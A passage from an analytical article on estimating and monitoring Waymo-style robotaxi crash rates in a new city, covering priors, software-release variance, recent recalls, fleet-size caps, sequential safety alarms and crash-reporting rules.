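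Using Los Angeles as the comparison city also makes the evidence look better than it is, because it is the one large city with no serious crashes and was chosen after the results were known. The formulas require a crash-free record in both cities, and Phoenix and San Francisco have had three serious crashes between them. A fair assessment would name the comparison city in advance or include all the old cities, though including them all would require extending the theorem to records with crashes.

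### Where the confidence levels come from

The method protects against careless assumptions about a prior's shape, but it uses the assessor's stated figures without discounting them. In the first example, raising θ from 10% to 90% cut the required mileage from 476 million to 69 million, so an operator that wants quick approval has a reason to state a high θ.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the fraction of similar past systems, with similar verification, that met their targets. They expect the strongest support to come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They leave practical ways of doing this to future work.

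Treating each earlier launch as a trial allows a rough check for a new city. If the fleet met the target in all five of its existing cities, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives an estimated probability of 6/7, or 86%, that it will meet the target in the next. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is only 55%. The first estimate would reach 90% only after eight successes in a row. Both calculations also require knowing whether the fleet met the target in each city, and nobody knows this for serious crashes in Atlanta.

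The value of φ is no easier to justify. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) base it on how often the vehicle meets adverse scenarios. In their example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. They treat this drop as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as more winter evidence arrives. It is sensible to be more confident when adverse scenarios become less common, but they do not yet have a formula for deriving the 90% from the 14% and 9%, though they plan to develop one.

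Until then, an assessor can publish the result for several values of θ and φ, as in the Atlanta table, and let readers choose the row they believe. Salako and colleagues warn against trying different forms of belief and keeping the one that gives the best result.

### Cautious about one claim, optimistic about another

The most pessimistic prior for one safety question can be too favorable for another. Suppose a fleet has driven 100,000 crash-free miles in a new city, and an assessor is 90% confident that its injury crash rate is at most 0.5 per million miles. A regulator asks whether the rate is below 1 per million. The most pessimistic prior for that question places the remaining 10% of the probability just above 1, and with it the regulator can be 90% confident that the rate is below 1.

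An insurer wants the expected number of crashes instead. The regulator's prior gives 0.55 per million miles, but the insurer's worst-case prior gives 0.89. The insurer's prior puts the doubtful 10% of the probability at about 11 crashes per million miles. Claims at that rate would be very expensive, but the vehicle could easily drive 100,000 miles without a crash. If the insurer used the regulator's "conservative" prior, it would underestimate its expected claims by almost 40%. Using the insurer's prior would lead the regulator to report 96% confidence instead of 90%.

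When Zhao and colleagues took the worst prior for each of the same two kinds of question and used it for the other, both results were too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad call this kind of conservatism relative, not absolute. An assessor therefore has to search for the worst prior again for each claim, and a report that describes its prior as conservative should name the claim that prior was chosen for.

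### A worst case within the wrong model

The search considers every prior that fits the beliefs, but it assumes that every mile carries the same crash risk, independent of the other miles. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

Missing detail in the data causes a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a car should intervene in its own driving plan. This software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, and a coarse log may record only that it failed. They found that even a conservative use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

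Popov objects to single-rate models because fleet totals that leave out driving conditions are coarse in much the same way. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a fleet meets a target of 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and the fleet then drives 5 million easy miles without a crash. The assessor's confidence that the rate is below 1 per million miles rises to 99%. But if 40% of the new city's miles will be hard, and the fleet has 3 injury crashes per million hard miles, those miles alone add 1.2 to the overall rate, which puts it above 1. The assessor could not have discovered this by choosing a different prior within the single-rate model.

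The assessor could apply the method to easy and hard miles separately, with a target, a confidence level and a mileage for each. The 5 million easy miles would then not change the estimate for hard miles, and the fleet would have to drive hard miles to improve it.

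## Hazards and software changes that past data miss

Even a cautious prior relies on the assumptions that the new city has no new kinds of hazard and that the cars will drive there as they did before. In several of Waymo's recalls since 2025, one of these assumptions was doubtful. Such recalls rarely require taking the cars to a garage. Waymo changes the software or restricts where the cars may go, then tells NHTSA what went wrong.

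### Stopped school buses in Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for one, then drove on before the arm had retracted. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a software release dated August 20, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software has features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and after the change it sometimes wrongly calculated that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

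Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and every car had a fix by November 17. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so cars drove roughly 18 million miles on the faulty software. Waymo knows of 12 citations from those weeks, none involving a collision. That is 0.67 citations per million miles, which happens to equal Waymo's rate of injury crashes.

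Earlier driving couldn't have revealed this fault, because it didn't appear until September. Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July, but on older software. There is little sign that the fault was particular to Austin. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the school district there documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, but Waymo has driven about two and a half times as far in Austin. At least some Austin buses also film the cars that pass them, and a city without such cameras would have reported fewer violations from the same driving.

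The August release may not explain all the violations. Education Week (2026) reported nine in Atlanta since May 2025, a count that starts before the release. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin district told NHTSA of five more in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the violations it had identified came after the fix.

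At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

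Outsiders cannot calculate the violation rate since the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is confidential in NHTSA's public filing. The report also quotes Waymo as saying the company has had no citations since March.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and its filing describes no other event.

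By then the fleet had driven roughly 230 million miles. One event over that distance gives an interval of 0.0001 to 0.024 events per million miles, but nearly all of those miles were on dry roads. A useful rate would divide by the number of times a car encountered deep water on a fast road, which Waymo doesn't publish. Phoenix and Austin also have flash floods, so the fault could have appeared in the cities where Waymo already operated, but only if a car had reached a fast road while it was flooded.

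As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. That changes when and where the cars drive, so a forecast for San Antonio made in early April would no longer match the service. The event might not count as a crash under the SGO, because a car stranded in water may not have hit anything.

### Closed freeway lanes

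NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one Waymo car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 that drove past freeway ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on June 25.

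Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports another eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, notes that the last three came after another software update. California banned Waymo's vehicles from state freeways after three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame on November 5 and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles the next day. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the state's DMV as calling the freeway service an "imminent hazard". The ban took effect on November 11, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

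The two recalls cover 24 events in total. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn events, and its earlier filing mentions none. The rate of these events can't be calculated because Waymo doesn't publish its freeway miles separately.

This hazard appeared in an older city first. Phoenix had its six events one month before the Bay Area had its seven, although the cars missed signs in one place and cones in the other. An analyst who looked only at crashes on surface streets would have missed the hazard in both places.

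If none of the 24 entries ended in a collision, the chance of a collision on each entry could be as high as 12%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The true figure may be far lower, since the cars could detect people and vehicles in their way. But any collision would be at freeway speed, possibly with road workers, so even a small probability matters.

Unfamiliar hazards sometimes cause crashes. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where the car had obeyed a police officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026). Familiar hazards cause crashes too. In January 2026, according to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Any forecast based on past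 pedestrian crashes already allows for such crashes.

### Other countries and snow

Waymo has announced a service in Munich, its third location abroad after Britain and Japan. Riders won't be able to use it until late 2027, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You*.

In Britain and Japan, drivers keep left, so right turns cross oncoming traffic. In Munich, drivers share streets with trams and give way to traffic from the right at unmarked junctions. They may pass a stopped bus with its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace, so software that waits behind every stopped school bus would be wrong there.

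Engineers can read such rules in advance, but local habits are harder to learn. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which driving software had substantially more collisions when developers moved it to a new city without retraining it. They also cite work by Wayve, a British developer, whose large models could handle an unfamiliar city if it was similar enough to those in their training data. The models still needed local recordings for cities with very different traffic.

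The statistical evidence is also weaker for a city abroad. Waymo's between-city variance comes from American cities, so it doesn't measure how far a crash rate might shift in Munich. The human benchmark would have to come from German police records, which have their own definition of an injury and their own share of unreported crashes. The fleet's crash count would have to come from a source other than the SGO. An analyst could still start from 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, but the widest forecast interval calculated for Atlanta, 0.05 to 2.1, seems easier to defend than the usual interval of 0.48 to 0.89.

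Snow changes the physics as well as the traffic. The distance a car needs to brake is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, g is gravity and μ is the grip between tires and road. At 30 mph, a car needs about 13 meters on dry asphalt, where μ is around 0.7, and 46 meters on packed snow, where it is around 0.2. Snow also covers lane markings, narrows streets and pushes pedestrians off the sidewalk into the road. An operator can avoid a flooded road for an afternoon, but excluding snow in Minneapolis would close the service for much of the winter.

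### When one fault reaches every car

A snowstorm affects every car in a city on the same day, and a software fault can affect every car in the country that runs the software. Human drivers make mistakes too, but mostly independently, since one driver's bad eyesight doesn't impair other drivers.

The 13 Waymo freeway events in the spring recall were clustered on only three days. If they had been independent and spread over the 38 days from the first to the last, they would have averaged about one every three days, and the chance of seven or more on any given day would have been less than one in ten million.

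A hypothetical fleet drives 10 million miles a year in a new city. In nine years out of ten, on average, its software is sound and it has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. In the other year, a fault in every car raises the rate to 2.2. The long-run average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The table compares the fleet's injury crashes in a year with a Poisson forecast that uses only this average.

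| | Poisson with a rate of 0.67 | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes in a year | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Variance | 6.7 | 32.7 |
| 95% range | 2 to 12 | 1 to 25 |
| Chance of 13 or more | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of 20 or more | 1 in 40,000 | 7% |

The variance follows from

variance = λm + Vm²

where λ is the average rate, m the million miles and V the variance of the rate between states, here 0.26. The first term is ordinary chance. The second grows with the square of the mileage, so shared faults matter more as the fleet gets larger. If each of 200 cars instead had its own independent 10% chance of being faulty, the good and bad cars would nearly average out, and the variance would be only about 6.8.

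Intervals for the crash rate can also be wrong. The fleet has a 35% chance of ten sound years in a row, in which it would have about 50 crashes in 100 million miles. The resulting interval, 0.37 to 0.66 crashes per million miles, excludes the true long-run average. More miles in sound years would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

To estimate V, an analyst needs crash counts and miles for many separate software releases. Adding cities doesn't provide this, because even twenty cities that run the same software in the same year share one state, so the variance between their crash rates stays small. Jang's data covered only three releases, with uncertain mileage for each.

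A year is a long time for a fault to last, though. Waymo removed the school bus fault about two months after deploying it widely. In the example, a fault that lasted two months would add about three crashes instead of 17. The second term therefore depends largely on how quickly the operator notices a fault, and one that rarely causes crashes is hard to notice in crash data.

### Miles driven by old software

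Cars in a new city will run the latest software release, but most of Waymo's miles were driven on older releases. Giving those miles less weight is a compromise between counting them in full and ignoring them.

Suppose a fleet has had 134 injury crashes in 200 million miles on older releases, a rate of 0.67, and four in 10 million miles on the current one, a rate of 0.40. The discount formula for simulated evidence works here too:

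δ = 1 / (1 + sτ²)

Now s is the number of crashes on old software, and τ is the typical proportional change in the crash rate from the old software to the new. If τ is 30%, δ is 1 / (1 + 134 × 0.09), or 0.077. The old record then counts as about 10 crashes in 15 million miles. Adding the new record gives 14.3 crashes in 25.3 million miles, or 0.56 crashes per million miles.

The next table shows what the discount gains and loses. It takes 0.67 as the rate when calculating the errors, which are standard deviations.

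| Weight on old miles | Estimate | Error from chance | Typical bias from old software | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.077 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Giving the old miles full weight produces the smallest error from chance, which is the only kind of error an ordinary interval would show. Ignoring the old miles removes the bias but produces the largest total error. Discounting them leaves some bias and some error from chance, but the total is the smallest of the three.

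The estimate is 0.64 if τ is 10% and 0.50 if τ is 50%. Outsiders can't measure τ without the miles driven on each software release, but Waymo could calculate it from its own logs.

Counting old miles in full is probably cautious on average, because software tends to improve and older miles then overstate the risk. But in September 2025, a new release made the cars worse at handling school buses. A forecast for a city's first year also has to cover releases not yet written, which may differ from today's software as much as today's differs from the previous release.

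### An uncertainty budget for one forecast

These sources of error can be combined in one error budget. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's record will drive 5 million miles in its first year in an American city without snow. The forecast is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or 3.35 crashes that year. The table lists the standard deviation of each error as a percentage of the forecast.

| Source of uncertainty | Size | Do local miles reduce it? | Do more cities reduce it? |
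|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the crash count | 55% | Yes | No |
| Differences between cities | 31% | Yes, slowly | They only measure it better |
| Operating mix | 10% | Yes, quickly | A little |
| Software changes | 30% | Until the next release | Yes, if they run the same release |
| Human benchmark | 15% | No | No |
| Unknown hazards | No figure | Only for common hazards | Only for shared hazards |

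The 55% comes from the Poisson model, in which a count that averages 3.35 has a standard deviation of 1.83, or 55% of the average. The 31% is twice the between-city standard deviation estimated from Waymo's first four cities, because an estimate from four cities is so imprecise. The other three percentages are judgments, which assume that the planned routes are roughly right, that software releases change the crash rate by about 30%, and that the share of human drivers' crashes that go unreported is uncertain.

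Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so differences between cities, the operating mix and software together give an error of 44%. If the errors are roughly lognormal, the 95% interval for the city's crash rate is 0.27 to 1.4 per million miles, compared with 0.48 to 0.89 from partial pooling alone. When a regulator divides the forecast by the human rate, the benchmark raises the uncertainty of that ratio to about 47%, though it doesn't affect how many crashes will happen.

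In the first year, chance contributes more uncertainty than everything else. The Poisson model alone predicts between zero and seven crashes, and including the other items in the uncertainty budget widens that range to between zero and nine. After 50 million miles, the uncertainty from chance would be about 17%, and the other items would contribute more than chance if they stayed the same.

Data from a hundred cities would let us estimate precisely the average crash rate and how much cities vary around it, but the next city's rate would still typically differ from the average by about that much. Measuring the difference requires driving in that city. More driving by the fleet also doesn't improve the human benchmark, which requires better police records or surveys of unreported crashes.

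None of the intervals in the budget includes the last row. The interval of 0.27 to 1.4 allows for ordinary differences between cities and software releases, but not for a shared fault that quadruples the crash rate or a road condition that no car in the fleet has encountered.

### Putting a number on unknown hazards

An analyst can add the last row as a probability q that the city has a hazard outside the model, and a number h of extra crashes per million miles if it does. The expected crash rate becomes

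new forecast = old forecast + q × h

With a q of 5% and an h of 2, the forecast rises only from 0.67 to 0.77, but the chance that the true rate is above 2 per million miles rises from about 1 in 400 in the budget above to about 1 in 19. That difference would matter to an insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve and to a regulator deciding how large a fleet to allow.

The obvious objection is that the analyst has to invent both numbers. Waymo's recalls give only weak guidance. They involve four kinds of hazard (school buses, floods, closed freeway lanes and police directing traffic), and none is known to have raised Waymo's injury crash rate. Adding one imaginary hazard that raised the rate and one that didn't gives a one in six chance that the next such hazard will raise it, but the one-sided 95% upper limit is 53%. The analyst would also have to guess how many new hazards a city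 will bring. An opponent of robotaxis could therefore choose numbers that justify refusing any city, and an operator could choose numbers that reduce the extra term to almost zero.

The extra term also double counts some risk, because Waymo's rate of 0.67 already includes every surface-street crash caused by a surprise in its existing cities. The term should therefore cover only new kinds of hazard, such as the first winter, the first freeways or the first city abroad. For a sixth warm American city without freeway service, q should be small.

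Even so, leaving the term out sets q to zero, which is also an invented number and harder to defend after five such recalls in about a year. It seems best to publish the forecast without the term and show the result for two or three values of q and h on a separate line, because including the term in the main interval would hide which part comes from data.

A regulator who doesn't trust any value of q can still use h. If an unknown hazard added 2 injury crashes per million miles and nobody noticed, a fleet driving 5 million miles in its first year would have 10 extra crashes. A fleet limited to half a million miles before its first review would have 1 extra crash by then.

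## Updating the estimate after launch

A regulator can approve a launch in stages by capping the miles driven before the first review. At each review, it compares the crashes with the forecast and decides whether the fleet may grow. The right starting size depends on the upper end of the forecast, because the harm from an error in the estimated crash rate grows with the miles driven.

If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, which is roughly what Waymo's published miles and the 3,791 vehicles in its flood recall imply, 50 cars drive 2.5 million miles a year and a thousand drive 50 million. The uncertainty budget gave a forecast of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and an upper limit of 1.4. If the true rate is at that limit, 50 cars would have about two more injury crashes a year than forecast, and a thousand would have about 37 more. A regulator might reasonably accept that much uncertainty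 for the small fleet but not for the large one.

If the regulator will accept C crashes before the next review, the largest fleet it should allow is

N = C / (U × d × t)

where U is the upper limit on the rate, d is the million miles each car drives in a year, and t is the number of years until the review. The last column of the table uses five crashes and a review after six months.

| Upper limit, per million miles | Basis | Crashes a year at that rate, 50 cars | Crashes a year at that rate, 1,000 cars | Largest fleet |
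|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | Partial pooling alone | 2.2 | 45 | 225 |
| 1.4 | The uncertainty budget | 3.5 | 70 | 140 |
| 2.1 | The widest spread between cities | 5.3 | 105 | 95 |
| 2.67 | The average rate plus a hazard that adds 2 | 6.7 | 134 | 75 |

C is an average, so a fleet of 140 cars at the upper limit would still have more than a one-in-three chance of more than five crashes.

The rule counts every crash as a cost of the launch, although some of the trips would otherwise have had a human driver. If robotaxis replace human driving mile for mile, the harm is only the excess over the human benchmark B:

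N = E / ((U − B) × d × t)

where E is the number of extra crashes the regulator will accept. If U is below B, this version sets no limit, and a cap would probably cause injuries by keeping people in more dangerous cars. For injury crashes, Waymo is in that position in all five of its published areas. For serious crashes in Atlanta, the one-sided upper limit is 0.35 per million miles and the benchmark is 0.22, so accepting one extra serious crash a year gives a fleet of about 150. The limit would disappear after 13.6 million miles without a serious crash. Robotaxis also drive empty and attract new trips, and those miles replace nobody's driving, so the right cap is somewhere between the two rules.

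### An alarm for a rate worse than forecast

If the forecast is right, a hundred cars would drive 5 million miles in their first year and have 3.35 injury crashes on average. The regulator can set an alarm in advance at a crash count that would be unlikely at that rate. Seven or more crashes would happen about 5% of the time at the forecast rate and about 50% of the time at double that rate. An alarm set at six crashes would catch a doubled rate 66% of the time, but would give a false alarm 12% of the time at the forecast rate.

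More miles improve the trade-off.

| Million miles | Expected crashes | Alarm at | False alarm | Catches a doubled rate | Catches a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 5% | 28% | 57% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 7 | 5% | 50% | 87% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 12 | 4% | 69% | 98% |
| 20 | 13.4 | 20 | 5% | 93% | Over 99% |

A year without an alarm is weak evidence for the forecast rate, because fewer than seven crashes in 5 million miles is only about twice as likely at that rate as at double that rate.

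The false alarm rates also assume that the forecast rate is exactly 0.67. If the forecast has the 44% uncertainty from the budget, about one new city in ten would reach seven crashes, and many of those cities really would be more dangerous than average. Even with seven crashes, the estimate after combining them with the forecast is about 0.96 per million miles, less than a third of the human benchmark in Austin. A sensible response would be to hold the fleet at its present size and read the crash reports for a common cause. Suspending the service on that evidence alone would be hard to justify.

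A regulator or operator watching many cities should expect false alarms. Waymo has 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). If each area had its own alarm with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about even.

Fleet size also matters, because crash reports take time to arrive. A thousand cars would cover 5 million miles in about five weeks, and 50 cars would take two years. At a doubled crash rate, both fleets would average 6.7 crashes over that distance. But if the seventh report arrives a month late, the large fleet will average another 5.6 crashes during that month, and the small one another 0.3.

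### Checking every week

If the alarm is set at seven crashes in the first 5 million miles, the regulator can check the count as often as it likes. The count never falls, so any false alarm at an early check would also occur at the final check.

Testing every week whether the crashes so far would have less than a 5% chance at the forecast rate makes a false alarm more likely. Over 52 weekly tests and 5 million miles, a fleet that crashes exactly as often as forecast would set off at least one alarm about 13% of the time, and that figure rises as monitoring continues. Keeping the threshold at seven crashes beyond 5 million miles is worse, since a fleet at the forecast rate will reach seven after about 10 million miles on average.

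Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe one that US researchers use to check vaccine safety data every week. For a count c above the expected number μ, the test calculates

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

This is the logarithm of the ratio between the count's probability at the best-fitting rate and its probability at the forecast rate. The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches a critical value, which the analyst looks up for the planned length of monitoring. The critical value limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole period, however often the analyst checks the count.

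Suppose the regulator plans to monitor until the forecast number of crashes reaches 20, which takes about 30 million miles, and ignores any alarm based on fewer than three observed crashes. The critical value is then 3.29, and the alarm is triggered if the fleet reaches any of these counts within the distance shown.

| Injury crashes | Alarm if they happen within (million miles) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 |
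| 5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 15.8 |

Because the data are checked every week, seven crashes now trigger the alarm only if they happen within 3.3 million miles, instead of 5 million. Six crashes in the first 2 million miles would trigger it, but five would not, even though the chance of five or more would be about 1% in a single test.

This test detects a doubled rate 94% of the time, after about 10 million miles on average. It nearly always detects a tripled rate, after about 4 million miles. It misses a rate 50% above the forecast about half the time. Stopping after 7.5 million miles would reduce the chance of detecting a doubled rate to 51%. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three events before an alarm can make the test both more sensitive and faster, because it allows a lower critical value for the remaining alarms.

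This test wasn't designed to handle software updates. Suppose the fleet drives 10 million miles at the forecast crash rate and then receives a release that quadruples that rate. Because the good early record makes the change harder to detect, the alarm typically takes another 4 million miles to go off. If the analyst restarts the test with the release, the alarm takes about 2 million. But every restart adds its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so the regulator should restart only for major releases and decide beforehand which releases count as major.

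### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Scoring forecasts over many launches tests the forecasting method, whereas an alarm tests the forecast for one city. ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without a vehicle malfunction, calls for monitoring after release. According to Betschinske and colleagues' summary, this can include checking the accuracy of the risk estimate made at release.

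The logarithmic score used earlier to compare Jang's models can also score a forecast of crashes in a new city, if the forecaster publishes a probability for every possible crash count before launch and agrees on the mileage at which to score it. Higher scores are better. The table scores two forecasts for each of Waymo's areas, both based on the average injury crash rate in the other four. The narrow forecast allows only for random variation in the count, and the wide one adds a 31% spread between cities.

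| City | Forecast crashes | Actual crashes | Score, narrow | Score, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 67 | 52 | −4.7 | −4.1 |
| San Francisco | 56 | 55 | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Los Angeles | 41 | 58 | −6.1 | −4.5 |
| Austin | 14 | 11 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| Atlanta | 6 | 7 | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Total | 184 | 183 | −18.2 | −17.2 |

The narrow forecast scores better in three of the five cities but worse overall, mainly because it gave the Los Angeles result almost no probability. Across all five cities, the wide forecast gave the actual counts about 2.5 times the probability that the narrow one did, which is modest evidence for including the spread. This isn't a fair test, because the forecasts use crashes that happened after the launches and the 31% came from four of the same cities. A fair test would require forecasts published before the first driverless mile.

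The scores show which method is better, and the ratio of actual to forecast crashes shows how to correct its forecasts. Suppose four new cities have equal forecasts totaling 25 crashes but have 40. If the method were right on average, a total that high would happen only about 2% of the time, even with a 31% spread between cities. The forecaster should raise the next forecast, though probably by less than the 60% excess, and look for a reason. The operator may have moved on to harder cities, or the new releases may be worse.

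### Staged expansion and permit conditions

California reviews some stages of Waymo's expansion separately. In November 2025, the state's DMV approved a larger driverless area for the company that includes San Diego and Sacramento. In its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), Waymo then asked the Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for that area. According to the filing, Waymo validates its system before driverless operation in any new area, monitors it afterward and expands incrementally. The approved domain covers all road types, speed limits and hours, and all weather except widespread snow or ice. Within it, Waymo can change where and when its cars drive, so the mix of places and times that a forecast assumes can change without a new permit.

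Authorities can also restrict part of a service. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that California's freeway ban of November 11 applied to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Aguilar Prieto reports that Waymo's cars used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas before the company's nationwide pause. The ban removed freeways from the operating mix but left city streets open, where the record is much stronger.

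A crash alarm would not have led to that ban, because Waymo reported no collisions in the freeway events. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement from the association of state highway safety offices, argues for judging the technology by data from millions of miles instead of isolated incidents. That is right for estimating a crash rate, but a regulator also needs a way to act on events like several cars driving into closed lanes, which reveal a fault long before the crash rate does.

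California's 2026 rules provide some data for updating the estimate. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal news site. Companies must also report hard braking during testing on roads with limits of 35 mph or higher. California DMV defines hard braking as slowing by at least 3 meters per second while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for half a second or more. These reports could supply the near misses for a forecast before launch, but companies don't have to file them for commercial deployment. Emergency officials can also order cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to California DMV.

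A fixed cap on fleet size is simpler. A revised bill in Washington, DC, would have allowed each operator 200 vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*), but it stalled in committee within days (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, 200 of them would drive 10 million, enough for an alarm to catch a doubled injury rate about 69% of the time, but regulators would make little use of that information if the cap never rose.

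### What US crash data can monitor

Federal crash reports arrive fairly quickly. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that about half of all ADS crash reports will be due within five days and the rest monthly. NHTSA rejected quarterly reporting for the milder crashes because companies can change the software over the air at any time. The public files are less useful for monitoring because NHTSA removes the day of each crash and leaves only the month and year, so an outsider can't run a weekly test.

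IIHS concluded in July 2026 that the present system "isn't good enough" for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. The crash data in its own study, for example, ended in December 2024, so the study missed more than 80% of the driverless miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) proposed as a practical standard that a researcher should be able to download the latest data, run a program and get usable results. Duplicate reports and very minor incidents make that impossible now. IIHS asked for one up-to-date record per crash, injury codes that match police data, and monthly miles by location for every fleet.

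Mileage data would make the biggest difference. Suppose a city has had seven injury crashes, and outsiders know only that the fleet has driven between 2.5 and 10 million miles. At the forecast rate, the chance of seven or more crashes would be about 1 in 600 over 2.5 million miles and 1 in 2 over 10 million, so the same count could be a serious warning or an ordinary result. With monthly mileage for each city, anyone could tell which it was, including for companies other than Waymo.

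NHTSA kept the order in its current form. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it also declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on companies. However, it plans a rulemaking to turn the order into a regulation.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The SELF DRIVE Act would require quarterly reports of total miles with the system engaged, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A national total would provide a crash rate for each company but not for a new city. The AV Safety Data Act would require monthly miles by software version, road type and location, according to congress.wiki's *AV Safety Data Act*. Those figures would also let outsiders restart the sequential test for each release and estimate how much crash rates change between releases.

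The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to monitor them in service and report safety-critical events to the authorities. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor the vehicles it authorizes and publish reports on their performance. An analyst in Munich or London would still need crash and mileage data for that city from the operator or the regulator.

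### A template for reporting an estimate

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states the outcome, exposure, driving conditions, data process and comparison behind a safety claim before anyone interprets the data. A forecast should also state its prior and the result that would change the decision. The operator or regulator should publish all of this before launch, along with the human benchmark if the forecast will support a comparison with human drivers. The example below is for 100 cars with Waymo's record entering a warm American city.

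| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Crashes with any reported injury, counted per fleet vehicle, on surface streets |
| Miles | No driverless miles in the city so far; 5 million planned in the first year |
| Sources pooled | 183 crashes in 271.3 million miles in five areas through June 2026, on all software releases |
| Prior | Average of 0.67 per million miles with a standard deviation of 44%, worth about 5 crashes in 8 million miles |
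| Interval | 0.27 to 1.4 per million miles; zero to nine crashes in the first year |
| Exclusions | Freeways, snow, and kinds of hazard the fleet has never met |
| Result that would change the decision | A seventh injury crash within the first 5 million miles stops the fleet from growing until a review finds the cause or rules out a common one |
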